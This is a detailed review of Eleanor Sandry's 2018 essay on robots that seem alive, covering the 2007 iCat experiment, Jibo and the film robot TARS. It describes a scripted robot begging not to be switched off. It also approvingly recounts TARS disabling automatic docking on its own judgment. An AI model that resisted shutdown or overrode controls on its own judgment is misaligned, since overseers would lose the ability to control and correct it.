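# Eleanor Sandry's essay "Aliveness and the Off-Switch in Human-Robot Relations"

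## The essay, its question and the theories of communication it uses

*Aliveness and the Off-Switch in Human-Robot Relations* (2018) is an essay by Eleanor Sandry, a communication scholar at Curtin University in Western Australia. It is about the impression some robots give people of being somewhat alive and having a personality of their own, which Sandry calls "aliveness", or sometimes "liveliness". She thinks this impression helps people work with robots but can also lead them to forget that a robot is a machine they can switch off. Much of the essay is about how to keep the benefit while still remembering that the robot is a machine.

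Peter Lang published the essay in November 2018 as chapter 2 (pages 51–66) of *Human-Machine Communication*, edited by Andrea L. Guzman. It is not in *Social Robots*, the 2016 collection edited by Marco Nørskov. Most of the chapters in Guzman's volume grew out of a conference for communication scholars in Fukuoka, Japan, in June 2016, where Sandry gave a paper on "power, aliveness and the off-switch", according to her curriculum vitae (2024). Guzman recalls in the preface that scholars in this area at first met resistance to the idea of a machine as a communicator. This may be why Sandry devotes so much of a short chapter about off-switches to theories of communication.

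Sandry took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge, worked in information technology for about ten years, emigrated to Australia and in 2012 completed a doctoral thesis on robots and "otherness", the difference between oneself and whoever or whatever one meets. In it she argued for valuing that difference in communication instead of treating it as a problem. In *The Human-Robot Relationship*, an episode of Curtin's podcast The Future Of, she traced her interest to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people share a society with machines that think and talk nothing like them. She said in the same interview that robots don't have emotions, not in any humanlike way. Asked whether a robot could ever become self-aware, she said she had no idea.

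Sandry opens the essay by asking how robots will communicate with people once they share homes and workplaces, whether a robot's communication style should strengthen the sense that it is a somewhat living assistant or friend, and whether it is worth respecting a robot's agency while keeping in mind that it has an off-switch. She does not argue that robots are conscious or have rights. She immediately acknowledges that a short chapter can't answer her questions in full, and offers a starting point for discussion and a method of looking at the same interaction through several theories in turn. Her cases are a laboratory experiment with a robot called iCat, the home robot Jibo and the film robot TARS. She chose them because papers, videos, advertising and film dialogue showed the interactions in some detail. She ran no experiment of her own, so her readings can suggest what makes a robot seem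 alive, but finding out how many people feel this, and how strongly, would require data from other studies.

### Craig's traditions

Sandry takes her theories of communication from Robert T. Craig's *Communication Theory as a Field* (1999). Craig argued that communication theorists mostly ignored one another, and he cited a count that found 249 distinct theories in seven textbooks, with 195 of them appearing in only one book. To remedy this, he sorted theories by how they define communication, and therefore by what they count as a failure of communication, into seven traditions: rhetorical, semiotic, phenomenological, cybernetic, sociopsychological, sociocultural and critical. He wanted followers of the traditions to argue with each other, not to merge the traditions, and he wrote out a grid of the objections they might raise. Sandry uses five of the seven and combines the cybernetic with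 the semiotic, which gives her four points of view.

In Craig's account, cybernetic theorists study communication as information processing, and when it fails they look for noise, overload or a bug. Semiotic theorists study how signs carry meaning between people and worry about misunderstanding. In Sandry's combined *cybernetic-semiotic* view, a robot should exchange precise information with people in a language or signs they already know. By this standard, a robot museum guide does well if visitors hear the right dates and understand them.

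A *sociocultural* theorist would judge the same guide by whether it fits a role that visitors recognize, because on this view communication is how people produce and maintain a shared understanding of the world. A guide that recited every date correctly while facing away from visitors would not meet this standard.

The *sociopsychological* tradition is about influence. Its theorists study what effect a message had and how the listener's existing attitudes and beliefs helped or hindered it. One work Sandry cites is about a robot that encourages people to take their medication, where success means that the patient takes it.

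The remaining tradition is the phenomenological one, which treats communication as the experience of otherness. It doesn't require anyone to transmit exact information, share a culture or persuade. It requires staying open to something different from oneself without trying to remove the difference. An example might be the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who notices that it jams on cables but cleans well under the bed, and who tidies the floor accordingly, without treating the machine as either a pet or a simple tool.

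Designers who think in cybernetic-semiotic, sociocultural or sociopsychological terms have good reason to build robots that resemble people. They need a shared code, and people already have one in speech and facial expression. The roles that visitors or families will recognize, such as guide, child or friend, are mostly human. A sad face or a plea influences people because they are used to responding to these in each other. On these views, any difference between robot and human is a problem to reduce. For a phenomenologist of Sandry's kind, the difference is part of what makes the meeting worth having, and designers gain nothing by hiding it.

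Craig's own descriptions don't divide quite so neatly. Cybernetics by itself has no bias toward the human, since its theorists look for the same processes in living and nonliving systems, and two computers can exchange information without having faces. The preference for likeness comes from the semiotic half, and only because the signs have to be ones that humans read easily. Phenomenology in Craig's version concerns authentic *human* relationships, and one of the everyday beliefs he connects with it is that people should seek common ground as well as respect differences. Sandry takes her stricter emphasis on difference from John Durham Peters and Amit Pinchevski, who draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and object that communication aimed at eliminating difference does a kind of violence to the other person. Levinas had only human others in mind, but Sandry extends the idea to machines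 with help from Don Ihde's "quasi-other", a technology that people meet as if it were another being.

Sandry does not use the rhetorical or critical traditions. The lack of critical theory is a pity, because critical theorists ask whose power a way of talking serves, and a company that sells lovable robots has an obvious interest in people seeing them that way.

### The 2015 paper on machinelike robots

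Sandry had worked out much of this argument three years earlier, in *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots* (2015). There she argues against the assumption, which she finds in both science fiction and laboratories, that people will get on best with robots shaped like humans or animals. Isaac Asimov expressed this view in an essay. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet at MIT, wanted dealing with a sociable robot to be like dealing with another person.

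Sandry sees Edmund Husserl's idea of "pairing" behind the assumption. According to this idea, people understand an unfamiliar body by analogy with a familiar one. But Husserl never said how much resemblance pairing requires. It works with Kismet, a robot with a cartoonish face, while very close copies of humans make some people uneasy. There is also a practical objection. Engineers who model a robot on humans give up ways of sensing and moving that no human has, which narrows the range of skills in a mixed team of people and robots.

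Sandry also does not rely on the "media equation", Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people automatically treat machines socially. She cites a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which every participant went up to the highest electric shock. Some of Milgram's participants, who believed they were shocking a person, refused to go that far.

Her alternative is the *machinelike* robot, shaped like neither a human nor an animal, and her main example comes from bomb disposal. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan steered PackBot and Talon robots by radio, using controllers much like those for computer games. The robots had very little autonomy and weren't designed to show emotion. Soldiers still gave them names and genders and called them brave, so their response did not depend on resemblance. One robot, Sgt. Talon, had a reputation for reliability and had kept working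 after a couple of detonations in front of it. The one time it broke down, a bomb-disposal team lost the replacement they sent in, and one of the personnel suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down because it knew something bad would happen. Soldiers who brought in a damaged robot wanted that robot fixed, not a new one. The repair technicians also spoke of robots "starting to look alive again", but they were pragmatic about replacing those beyond repair.

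Sandry explains how a radio-controlled robot can seem to have a personality by borrowing the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "small behaviors", the glances, gestures and positionings that people read in each other whether or not anyone intends them. A robot's camera swivels, or its arm jerks because the radio link is poor, and over time the operator learns that machine's quirks. Ian Roderick, whom she cites, explains the attachment differently: soldiers value the robots for saving lives, which doesn't require a mistaken belief that the robots are autonomous. Sandry accepts that lifesaving matters but holds that the soldiers' words also show *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Both explanations could be true, and her evidence, mostly press interviews and other published accounts, can't distinguish between them. It probably also favors touching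 stories, though she mentions online threads suggesting that some teams were less fond of robots with irritating habits.

Sandry's other example, AUR, is less dramatic and better controlled. It is a robotic desk lamp that Guy Hoffman built at MIT. In his experiments, a participant followed instructions hidden under a set of flaps to direct the lamp toward one of three lecterns and make it shine in a given color. In "reactive" mode, AUR simply followed commands. In "fluency" mode, its program learned the sequence and began to move the lamp before the command came, so the pair got faster with practice. Hoffman had made AUR look as much like a normal desk lamp as he could, to discourage people from seeing a person or an animal in it, but one participant still reported having become "good friends" with the lamp, and another thought of it as possibly an animal.

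Sandry is most interested in a moment when a participant mistakenly directed AUR to the wrong lectern. The lamp turned first toward the lectern its program had learned to predict, then back toward the participant, who paused, saw the error and corrected it. She argues that to respond this way, the participant had to trust that the lamp might remember the task better than they did.

She draws the term *tempered anthropomorphism* from these cases and uses it again in the 2018 essay. Someone who responds to a robot in this way reads its movements as meaningful, partly as they would a person's, but stays aware that it is a machine with non-human abilities. She pairs the term with "zoomorphism", for robots that remind people of animals. Sandry thinks some such reading is unavoidable, because people make sense of whatever seems alive by comparing it with something they have met before, so telling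 them to stop would be pointless. She considers it more important that something keeps the comparison in check, as happens with cars and computers, which people name and talk to but still switch off, sell or recycle.

The lamp fits this description well, though only for the length of a laboratory session. The soldiers are a harder case than Sandry allows. She notes that they keep sending their robots into danger, and takes this as a sign that they understand the robot's "life" to be expendable. But armies also send dogs and people into danger, as she says in the same passage, so this alone can't show that soldiers see the robot as a machine. Nor did the robots' machinelike shape stop soldiers from becoming so attached that they turned down a new one. She concedes that tempering may be harder with robots than with cars. Press reports at the time raised the worry that operators might hold back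 a favorite robot even when it was the best one for the job, but she found no evidence that they did.

In the 2015 work, people mostly temper their anthropomorphism without designers' help, because a bomb-disposal robot or a lamp is so obviously not a person. By 2018 Sandry is writing about robots with voices, jokes and expressive faces, and designers now need to remind people that these are not human. In a talk that November, *Virtuous human-robot assemblages*, she described tempered anthropomorphism as a process that ensures people are "continually reminded" that the robot is a machine.

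### Switching off, erasing and destroying

The off-switch, mentioned in passing in the 2015 paper, gives the essay its title and stands for three acts worth distinguishing. Switching a robot off cuts its power, which someone can later restore. Erasing it permanently deletes its memory and personality, even if the body remains intact. Destroying it means losing the body, even if copies of its data exist elsewhere.

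When Sandry writes that people can usually switch robots off "without lasting damage", she means cutting their power. But in the experiment she opens with, participants had heard that turning the dial would permanently wipe the iCat's memory and personality, so any reluctance they felt may have been about erasing the robot rather than cutting its power. Soon afterwards she wonders whether owners would leave a household robot to its "death" in a fire. The fire would destroy the robot but probably not erase its personality, since she adds that a copy would likely be safe in cloud storage. She leaves open whether anyone would remember this while the house was burning.

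The distinction affects how much it helps to remind people that a robot is a machine. The reminder should help someone who can't bring themselves to switch a robot off for an hour, because they have perhaps forgotten what it is. But someone who is reluctant to erase a personality that has built up over months may still understand that the robot is a machine, since machines do lose data and the owner would miss it. Sandry partly addresses this by advising that a well-designed robot should not appear able to "die" and lose its memories instead of having them saved, unless death is part of the game, as it is with the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet.

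Backing up Sgt. Talon's software would have done little for the soldiers. According to Sandry, the quirks of such robots came from the machine's physical state and the conditions it worked in. A new Talon with the same software would therefore have been a different robot, and the individual would have been lost with its body. A soldier who asked for a repair instead of a replacement could have been thinking quite clearly about machines.

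## The 2007 experiment on switching off a talking robot

Sandry's first case is an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, which Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) described in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* The title comes from the song that HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, sings more and more slowly as an astronaut removes its memory modules. The researchers reasoned that people who see a robot as a machine should have no trouble switching it off with its owner's permission, while people who see it as alive should hesitate. They measured how long people hesitated and tested whether it was longer when the robot was intelligent or "agreeable", meaning friendly and cooperative.

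### The game and the dial

The robot was iCat, a 38-centimeter machine with a cat's face, built by Philips Research. Small motors moved its eyebrows, eyes, eyelids, mouth and head. Before meeting it, participants read that the study's purpose was to develop the robot's personality through a game. They also read that they would have to switch it off afterwards with a dial, which would erase all its memory and personality forever.

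The experimenter then left each participant alone with the robot and a laptop. For eight minutes the participant and the robot played Mastermind as a team, working out a hidden sequence of colors from feedback on their guesses. The robot suggested colors and showed them in its ears. The experimenter was controlling it from a second room, following a script and using software that calculated the suggestions, so the robot had no personality to develop.

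The robot gave some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. It also either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. This gave four versions of the robot, and each participant met only one.

After the game, the experimenter told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" As the participant turned the dial, the robot's speech slowed down like HAL's, and it sped up again if they turned the dial back. At the end of the dial, the robot went silent and moved into an off pose. Participants were free to leave the robot on, and nobody pressed them to switch it off. The claim in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* that an observing scientist forced them is therefore wrong.

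The researchers recruited 49 people, most of them connected with the university. They dropped the first seven because a software error had given them the same puzzle several times, and another four because of irregularities in the procedure (one had switched the robot off before being asked to). The remaining 38 all switched the robot off. The researchers defined hesitation as the time from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached its off position.

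| Version of the robot | Participants | Mean hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, agreeable | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| Unintelligent, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Intelligent, not agreeable | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Unintelligent, not agreeable | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 |

The robot's intelligence and agreeableness each had a statistically significant effect on how long participants hesitated (p = .048 and p = .015). The best-known comparison, 34.5 seconds against 11.8, is between a robot with both traits and one with neither. The effect of each trait separately is smaller. Participants took about 25 seconds with the intelligent robot and 15 with the unintelligent one, and about 25 with the agreeable robot and 13 with the non-agreeable one.

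The interaction between the robot's manners and its intelligence was not significant, so the table is not good evidence that manners matter more in an intelligent robot. Bartneck and colleagues warned that the groups were small and that readers should treat the results "with great care". Their caution was justified, because the 34.5-second average comes from only eight people, who varied so much that its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 54 seconds.

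### Sandry's reading

Sandry wants to explain how a robot could develop enough personality in eight minutes to make people pause. She notes that, in cybernetic-semiotic terms, iCat gave precise information by naming a color aloud and showing the same color in its ears. She links this clarity to the impression that the robot was intelligent, which grew with the quality of its suggestions. The participants' ratings support the point about quality, averaging 5.4 for the good adviser's choices and 2.5 or 2.9 for the poor adviser's, depending on its manners. But the two advisers spoke equally clearly, so the experiment can't show what clarity contributed.

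Her sociocultural point is about politeness. A robot that asks before making a suggestion behaves like a considerate teammate, so it seemed to want to work with the person, and participants could see it as a "lively" partner. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. When the researchers asked participants how strongly they had felt part of a partnership or team, the average ratings were higher with the polite robot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A larger study might have found a significant difference.

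Sandry treats the plea as a sociopsychological attempt at persuasion. She also watched the researchers' video and noticed that iCat's facial expressions and head and neck movements strongly reinforced the impression of distress, an effect the researchers don't discuss in their paper. She thinks the voice and face, together with the warning about erasure, probably made switching the robot off feel like a form of "death", at least for that version of it. She adds that the plea had more influence on people who had come to see the robot as a teammate.

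The experiment is least able to support this last claim, because every robot pleaded. To measure the plea's effect, the researchers would also have needed robots that did not plead, a comparison that Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) later made in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* All 38 people switched the robot off, so if the plea was meant to persuade them to leave it on, it failed and at most delayed them.

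Two details in the results also complicate Sandry's account. She writes that many people hesitated both before and while turning the dial, but turning it took less than two seconds on average in every group, and less than one second with the intelligent, agreeable robot. Nearly all the waiting came before the voice began to slow. Participants also took longer to switch off the intelligent robot than the unintelligent one, even though they enjoyed playing with it significantly less, so enjoyment alone doesn't explain the delay.

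If people hesitate to switch off a robot after one short game, Sandry asks, might those who have lived with one for a long time think twice about switching it off, or about leaving it behind in a house fire? She also mentions a related fear, which she attributes to Sherry Turkle and Anne Gerdes, that relations with robots could lead people to value human trust and friendship less.

The iCat study is of little use in predicting whether an owner would leave a robot behind in a fire. Waiting half a minute was safe for the participants, but it could be dangerous in a burning house, and the danger might well stop an owner from hesitating. The participants also had to do something to the robot, while an owner would only have to leave it. On the other hand, the experimenter had told the participants to switch the robot off, while an owner might have nobody telling them to leave it until the firefighters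 arrived.

### Whether hesitation shows aliveness

The measure is a problem for both Sandry and the researchers. The clock was already running while the robot begged, so people probably spent some of the recorded time listening, and they spent some of it talking to the robot. In KAZU's *No Mercy For Robots*, a radio report on the experiment, Bartneck recalled people telling the robot that they were sorry but it had to be done, and then still not doing it. One woman told the robot she would switch it off and then didn't, at least not straight away. People who apologize to a robot are certainly treating it socially, but they may not think it is alive, since people also apologize to furniture.

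Bartneck and colleagues used Reeves and Nass's media equation to argue that people who hesitated longer before switching off the robot saw it as more alive. People return favors to computers that have helped them, so they might also want to spare a helpful robot. But sparing it only makes sense if switching it off is bad for the robot, and the researchers argued that this is only possible if the robot is to some degree alive.

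Bartneck and colleagues raised another possible reason for hesitating, which is that a cleverer robot may simply look more expensive, and people are slower to smash a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one. They replied that someone about to kill a horse would worry about taking a life before worrying about the money. The comparison only helps if participants already saw the robot as alive, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. The researchers accepted that they needed a separate measure of animacy, their word for how alive a robot seems. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) made the same argument about an experiment in which people smashed small crawling robots with a hammer. They called the idea that participants saw the robots as "sort of alive" a speculation meant to stimulate discussion.

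Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) added the separate measure in a follow-up with 62 people from a university in Kyoto, reported in *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* The game, the warning and the plea were much the same. Participants played with either iCat or Robovie II, a taller robot with arms, and afterwards rated it on six scales such as "dead" to "alive" and "mechanical" to "organic". People who rated the robot as more intelligent also tended to rate it as more alive (a correlation of .555). Hesitation did not correlate significantly with either rating.

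This is the most direct test of the 2007 inference, and the result neither supports nor refutes it. Both robots gave good advice, and including a stupid robot might have produced a wider spread of ratings and a clearer relationship. Still, the researchers seem not to have taken the result into account. *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment* (2007), an earlier report on the Kyoto experiment, suggests that behavior may matter more than body in making a robot seem alive. Its reason is that the quality of iCat's advice changed hesitation in Eindhoven, while the choice of robot changed neither animacy nor hesitation in Kyoto. That comparison again treats hesitation as a measure of animacy.

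Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, pointed out that the 2007 researchers had not asked participants whether iCat seemed alive. In their own study, they asked people why they hesitated. They told participants in Glasgow to hit a humanoid robot called Pepper with a mallet, stopped them before they did, and analyzed interviews with 65 of them. Thirty had needed time to take in the request, and 25 mentioned the cost of the robot. But 33 also spoke of Pepper as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. The proportions may have been different in Eindhoven, because hitting a robot is a stranger request than turning a dial.

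The warning about erasure may also have made participants hesitate. Bartneck told Popular Science in 2018 that people hesitate "in particular" if the robot would lose its memory or personality. All the participants had read the warning, so it alone can't explain why some groups waited longer than others, but erasing a helpful partner destroys more than erasing a useless one. The researchers had no group that could switch the robot off and on again, so they couldn't measure how much of the hesitation was about erasure.

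The participants' obedience also doesn't show that they saw iCat as a mere machine. The procedure drew on Milgram's experiments, and a scientist made the request. *Good News*, an IEEE Spectrum article about the study, raises the less comfortable possibility that people will permanently deactivate something they see as partly alive because an authority figure tells them to.

### Opposite lessons for designers

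Bartneck and colleagues concluded that designers should make robots intelligent and agreeable to maximize their perceived animacy. They called for a discussion of the ethics of human-robot relationships, but offered little argument for why a robot should seem as alive as possible.

Sandry sees a difficulty in the same result. Anyone would want good advice and good manners from a robot partner, and she accepts that the designs that best support collaboration are also likely to seem the most "lively". She therefore wants robots to stay helpful and polite while also communicating clearly that they are machines.

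By 2018 Bartneck sounded closer to Sandry's position. He told Popular Science that the robots of the day "do not care" whether they stay on, and that people should respect their creations without being fooled by science fiction. But he was advising people, while Sandry wants the robot's design to help them take this attitude.

The iCat experiment gives some reason to doubt that reminders would be enough. Participants knew before the game that they would have to switch the robot off with a dial, and many still hesitated. Sandry could fairly answer that this reminder came from the experimenter, while the robot's own words and expressions worked against it. A better test of her advice would be an iCat that told people its memory was safely stored and that they could switch it on again tomorrow.

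## Jibo, TARS and the case for a robot that shows it is a machine

Sandry's second case is Jibo. Unlike the iCat in Eindhoven, Jibo came with a promise that its memories would be safe, and one of its developers said the team wanted people to remember that it was a robot. Sandry finds that much of the rest of its design worked against that aim. She then turns to TARS, a robot in a science fiction film, as a better example.

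### Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal, who had built Kismet, presented Jibo in July 2014, but it reached homes only after a long delay. Jibo was about 11 inches tall and weighed about six pounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet Jibo, the robot that wants to join your family* compared its shape to half a sphere on top of a cone. According to Robohub's *Designing Jibo* (2014), the outside firm that designed its appearance had never worked on anything like a robot and concluded that Jibo needed to be unlike any existing one.

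Sandry thinks Jibo looks like a sophisticated lamp. The flat side of its head is a screen, which usually shows a single round eye that can blink, crinkle or look sideways. Jibo can't move around the house, but its body turns on three axes, so it can face whoever is speaking, sway as if excited or hang its head.

In the 2014 promotional video, Jibo takes photographs, reads out emails and reminds people of appointments. The narrator places it somewhere between a family's things (house, car, toothbrush) and the family itself, and ends by calling it "one of the family". The slogan on the 2017 website was "He can't wait to meet you". In teaser videos, Jibo joked about having no hands and said it didn't feel like a robot.

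The conflict Sandry finds is clearest in a 2017 interview with Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on the prototype. He said the team had felt from the start that people shouldn't consider Jibo a living being, and had chosen "to remind people Jibo is in fact a robot". Sandry thinks its slightly mechanical voice was meant as one such reminder, but doubts that a voice is enough. But Pieraccini also said the team wanted Jibo to be unpredictable, so an owner who asked what it had dreamt last night would get a different answer every day. Sandry points out that many machines have a sleep mode but few dream, and that people associate unpredictability with living things. Pieraccini added that "Jibo could live forever", because the company could move its personality and stored information from the cloud into a new body.

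Sandry treats this last remark as another sign of confusion, but only its wording is confused. Moving a stored personality into a new body is something only a machine could do, and Sandry herself recommends it. "We keep a backup" would have described the same feature without suggesting that the robot was alive. The promise also depended on servers that the company later decided to shut down, as Hackaday's *Long Live Jibo, Our Adorable Robot Companion* (2019) reported.

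Two of Jibo's functions did show that it was a machine. During a video call, the caller could control Jibo's body, and the caller's face replaced Jibo's. Jibo's face was also a touchscreen, though the videos didn't emphasize this, possibly because touching its face to choose an option would make it seem less like a friend. Sandry says the video call might be "rather jarring" for people used to Jibo as a friend. She doesn't consider that a jarring moment might be the kind of reminder she is asking for that the robot is a machine.

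Sandry was working from advertising and interviews, so she could only predict how owners would respond. Some evidence came from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT. Her article *Why These Friendly Robots Can't Be Good Friends to our Kids* (2017, reprinted in Valley News) quotes Jibo's own lines. "I am a robot, but I am not just a machine," it says, before claiming to have a heart, though not a real one, and feelings, though not human ones. Jibo did tell people that it was a robot, but as the start of a joke that took most of it back. Turkle also quotes a Wired reviewer who had begun to think of Jibo as more like a person than an appliance and felt guilty about leaving it at home alone all day. He is only one reviewer, but he responded as Sandry feared people would.

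Jibo is also a problem for Sandry's 2015 argument that a machinelike shape helps people keep a robot's nature in mind. Jibo looks about as much like a lamp as AUR, the robotic desk lamp she discussed there, but it also tells jokes and asks for company, which evidently makes its shape a weaker reminder that it is a machine. By 2018 she puts more weight on what a robot communicates than on its shape.

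### TARS

TARS is a former military robot in *Interstellar*, Christopher Nolan's 2014 film about a space mission to save humanity. Its body is four upright slabs that join and divide to let it walk or handle things. It has a rather flat voice and no expressive face. During lift-off it jokes that the crew will make good slaves for its robot colony, and offers to flash a "cue light" whenever it is joking. Cooper, the pilot, asks for its humor setting, learns that it is 100 percent, and has it reduced to 75. The film also mentions settings for honesty, discretion and trust.

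Sandry thinks that the banter suits a tense moment among colleagues and that the light makes up for TARS's lack of facial expressions. The settings matter most to her because they remind the crew and the audience that TARS is a machine. Cooper and TARS still become friends, although TARS isn't cute and shows no interest in getting to know the crew beyond what the mission requires.

The friendship comes under strain when the crew considers sending TARS into a black hole to collect data. Cooper is moved that it would do this for them. TARS tells him that, as a robot, it has to do anything they say. Cooper replies that its cue light must be broken. TARS says, "I'm not joking," and flashes the light.

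Sandry notices that the flash can mean two things. If TARS is showing that the light works, its statement is true and it has no choice about going. But a flash also signals a joke, in which case TARS could refuse and is choosing to go. Its honesty setting of 90 percent doesn't settle the question. Either way, she observes, TARS doesn't plead or try to make Cooper feel guilty, unlike the iCat with its players.

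Later, saving the scientist Brand requires dropping TARS into the black hole. Brand protests that Cooper can't ask this of TARS, and Cooper answers that nobody has to ask a robot. TARS comforts her by saying the data it finds might still save the people on Earth. Sandry comments that only TARS's nonhuman form and abilities make the attempt possible. The rest of the film weakens this point, because Cooper follows TARS into the black hole moments later and both survive. Cooper is soon adjusting TARS's settings again.

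A robot in a film is weak evidence about how people respond to robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, wrote that she hated "elevating fiction to the same conversation as real engineering". Sandry defends using films because they place robots in richly imagined social situations, which seems fair as long as she is using TARS to describe a possible design. Designers could already build a humor setting. But the film can't show that the setting would work, because the screenwriters decided how Cooper would react to it.

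Even in the film, TARS's adjustable settings don't lead everyone to treat it as only a machine. Brand has been traveling with the same robot, and she is still upset at what Cooper wants to do with it. She may know that TARS is a machine and think it deserves to be asked anyway.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Jibo and TARS differ in almost every way. Jibo is a cute product for families, while TARS is military equipment on a dangerous mission, where people expect sacrifices. Jibo's makers could have tested Sandry's idea more directly by including a humor setting in only some of the robots they sold.

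### The technological other

Sandry wants people to value robots for more than their resemblance to humans, and she looks for support in the philosophy of otherness. For Levinas, ethics begins in meeting another human being, who is always more than one's idea of them. Ihde borrowed Levinas's word for otherness, "alterity", but called machines only quasi-others because he didn't think they were others in the way people are. In his account, people most directly relate to a technology as a quasi-other by anthropomorphizing it, which could mean anything from believing that a computer has humanlike intelligence to being fond of a particular object. Philosophers still debate how broadly the term applies, and Mykhailov (2025) asks whether AI systems are quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier technologies.

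Jibo fits Ihde's description of a quasi-other well, but Sandry objects that its humanlike talk and expressions push its real otherness into the background. If a machine becomes a quasi-other by seeming human, people will value it as a lesser human. She thinks TARS could be something better, a "technological other" that people treat differently from a human but still respect and value as a member of the team. Irwin had already used that phrase as a synonym for "quasi-other" in *Technological other/quasi other*, an essay about making video with digital tools. Sandry's contribution is to distinguish the two terms.

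Sandry's basis for respecting robots is unclear. For Levinas, meeting another person makes an ethical demand on us. Ihde kept the experience of meeting something other, but a machine can seem like another being without our owing it anything. Sandry brings respect back in, mainly on the grounds that robots have useful abilities that humans lack. Cranes also have such abilities, yet people can value a crane highly without respecting it as an other.

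TARS's obedience makes this harder. Cooper can change its personality with a sentence, and it may have to do whatever he says. A robot that obedient hardly exceeds Cooper's idea of it. In *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*, the slides for a 2013 conference panel, Bryson remarked that people want to make artificial "equals" over which they have complete dominion. Because Cooper can adjust it, the humor setting is a good reminder that TARS is a machine but a poor sign of otherness.

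Sandry's best answer is probably that respecting a robot means paying attention to what it does differently. She says that people in a human-robot team should work with the robot instead of trying to control it as a tool, and should support it where its nonhuman body puts it at a disadvantage. People can respect even an obedient machine by taking its judgment seriously when it differs from theirs, though this is a more modest kind of respect than a word borrowed from Levinas would suggest. A scene she doesn't discuss would have supported her case. TARS disables the ship's automatic docking because it doesn't trust one of the scientists, who later tries to dock with it, and Cooper is glad that TARS used its own judgment.

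### What Sandry recommends

Sandry makes cautious recommendations in the essay's final paragraph. She writes that robots of every shape should "communicate clearly about their machinelike nature". They should also not appear mortal unless, as with the Tamagotchi, death is central to the story and to the owner's relationship with the robot. She also thinks it might help to give robots flexible personalities that adapt to people's preferences, since some people will love Jibo, while she would rather have TARS, the giant sarcastic robot.

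She expects designers to worry that such clarity will weaken people's connection with their robots. She replies that recognizing the "absolute alterity" of robots will help people remember the skills that make robots good teammates. It should also remind them that robots demand "a new and different level and type of obligation" from the one they have toward human and animal companions, though she doesn't say what this obligation is.

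The advice about machine nature had a precedent in the Principles of Robotics, which were drawn up for a British research council in 2011 and are reproduced in Bryson's slides. One principle is that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". That principle was meant to stop designers from deceiving vulnerable users, but Sandry's reason is more hopeful. She thinks people will work better with a robot if they understand how it differs from them.

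Her exception for the Tamagotchi is more doubtful. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, cites the toy as a case of companies exploiting human empathy, and adds that it has led to fatal car accidents. Turkle describes Cozmo, a small toy robot that needed feeding and repair, and quotes its maker's chief executive saying that owners who neglect it "feel the pain of that". Almost any company could claim that neglect or death was part of its robot's story. Sandry would need a way to distinguish a game that people enter knowingly from one that is just good for sales.

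### Rival views

Breazeal would probably say that Sandry is worrying about the wrong thing. According to The Robot Report, she asked at Jibo's launch, "What if technology treated you like a human being?" Someone can hope machines will treat people that way without mistaking the machine for a person. In Popular Science's *Jibo Creator Cynthia Breazeal Is Building A Robot For Every Home*, she said that a family could use Jibo together, since it can look at and talk to a parent and then the children. According to Turkle, a friend who has debated her for years, Breazeal thinks people already manage different relationships with adults, children, animals and machines, and will learn to manage this one too.

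Sandry could agree that robots deserve a category of their own, but she would ask why, in that case, Jibo's makers advertised it as one of the family. Her 2015 paper also suggests a practical reply, that designers who treat humanlike communication as the ideal will tend to neglect what only a machine can do.

Turkle thinks the relationship itself is false, because a robot that asks for care leads people to become attached to it although it can't care about them. Children who practice on such a robot, she thinks, may learn a poor imitation of empathy. She says that children project their own feelings onto a doll but try to work out what a robot wants. In 2001 she, Breazeal and two colleagues introduced 60 children aged 8 to 13 to Kismet and another early robot, Cog. Kismet was out of order when Breazeal told an eight-year-old what it was made of and how long it had taken to build, but the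 boy still maintained that it was "sleeping with his eyes open, just like my dad does".

Sandry would presumably agree that robots shouldn't act needy, and point out that TARS doesn't. She could add that Kismet's face was designed to look expressive, and that Breazeal, not the robot, gave the explanation. But a breakdown is about as clear a reminder as there can be that a robot is a machine, and the boy still made it part of Kismet's life. The soldier who suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down because it sensed danger did much the same. Turkle describes striking cases but doesn't say how common they were, and she allows that adults may be able to catch themselves. Still, her article gives good reason to doubt that Sandry's reminders would work on young children, who were a large part of Jibo's intended audience.

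The philosopher Anne Gerdes, whom Sandry cites alongside Turkle, is more concerned with moral theory. She opposes the view that robots could gain moral status through people's relations with them, and prefers to start from Kant's account of duties and of respect for humanity. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2026) has since restated the view she opposes. People already treat simple robots *as if* they had minds, and Gerdes fears that such a theory would encourage them to drop the "as if" and lose sight of what matters between humans. Sandry has an answer to the worry about dropping the "as if", because her reminders are a way of keeping it in place. She is more exposed to Gerdes's objection to basing moral status on relations, because her new obligation also seems to grow out of people's relations with robots.

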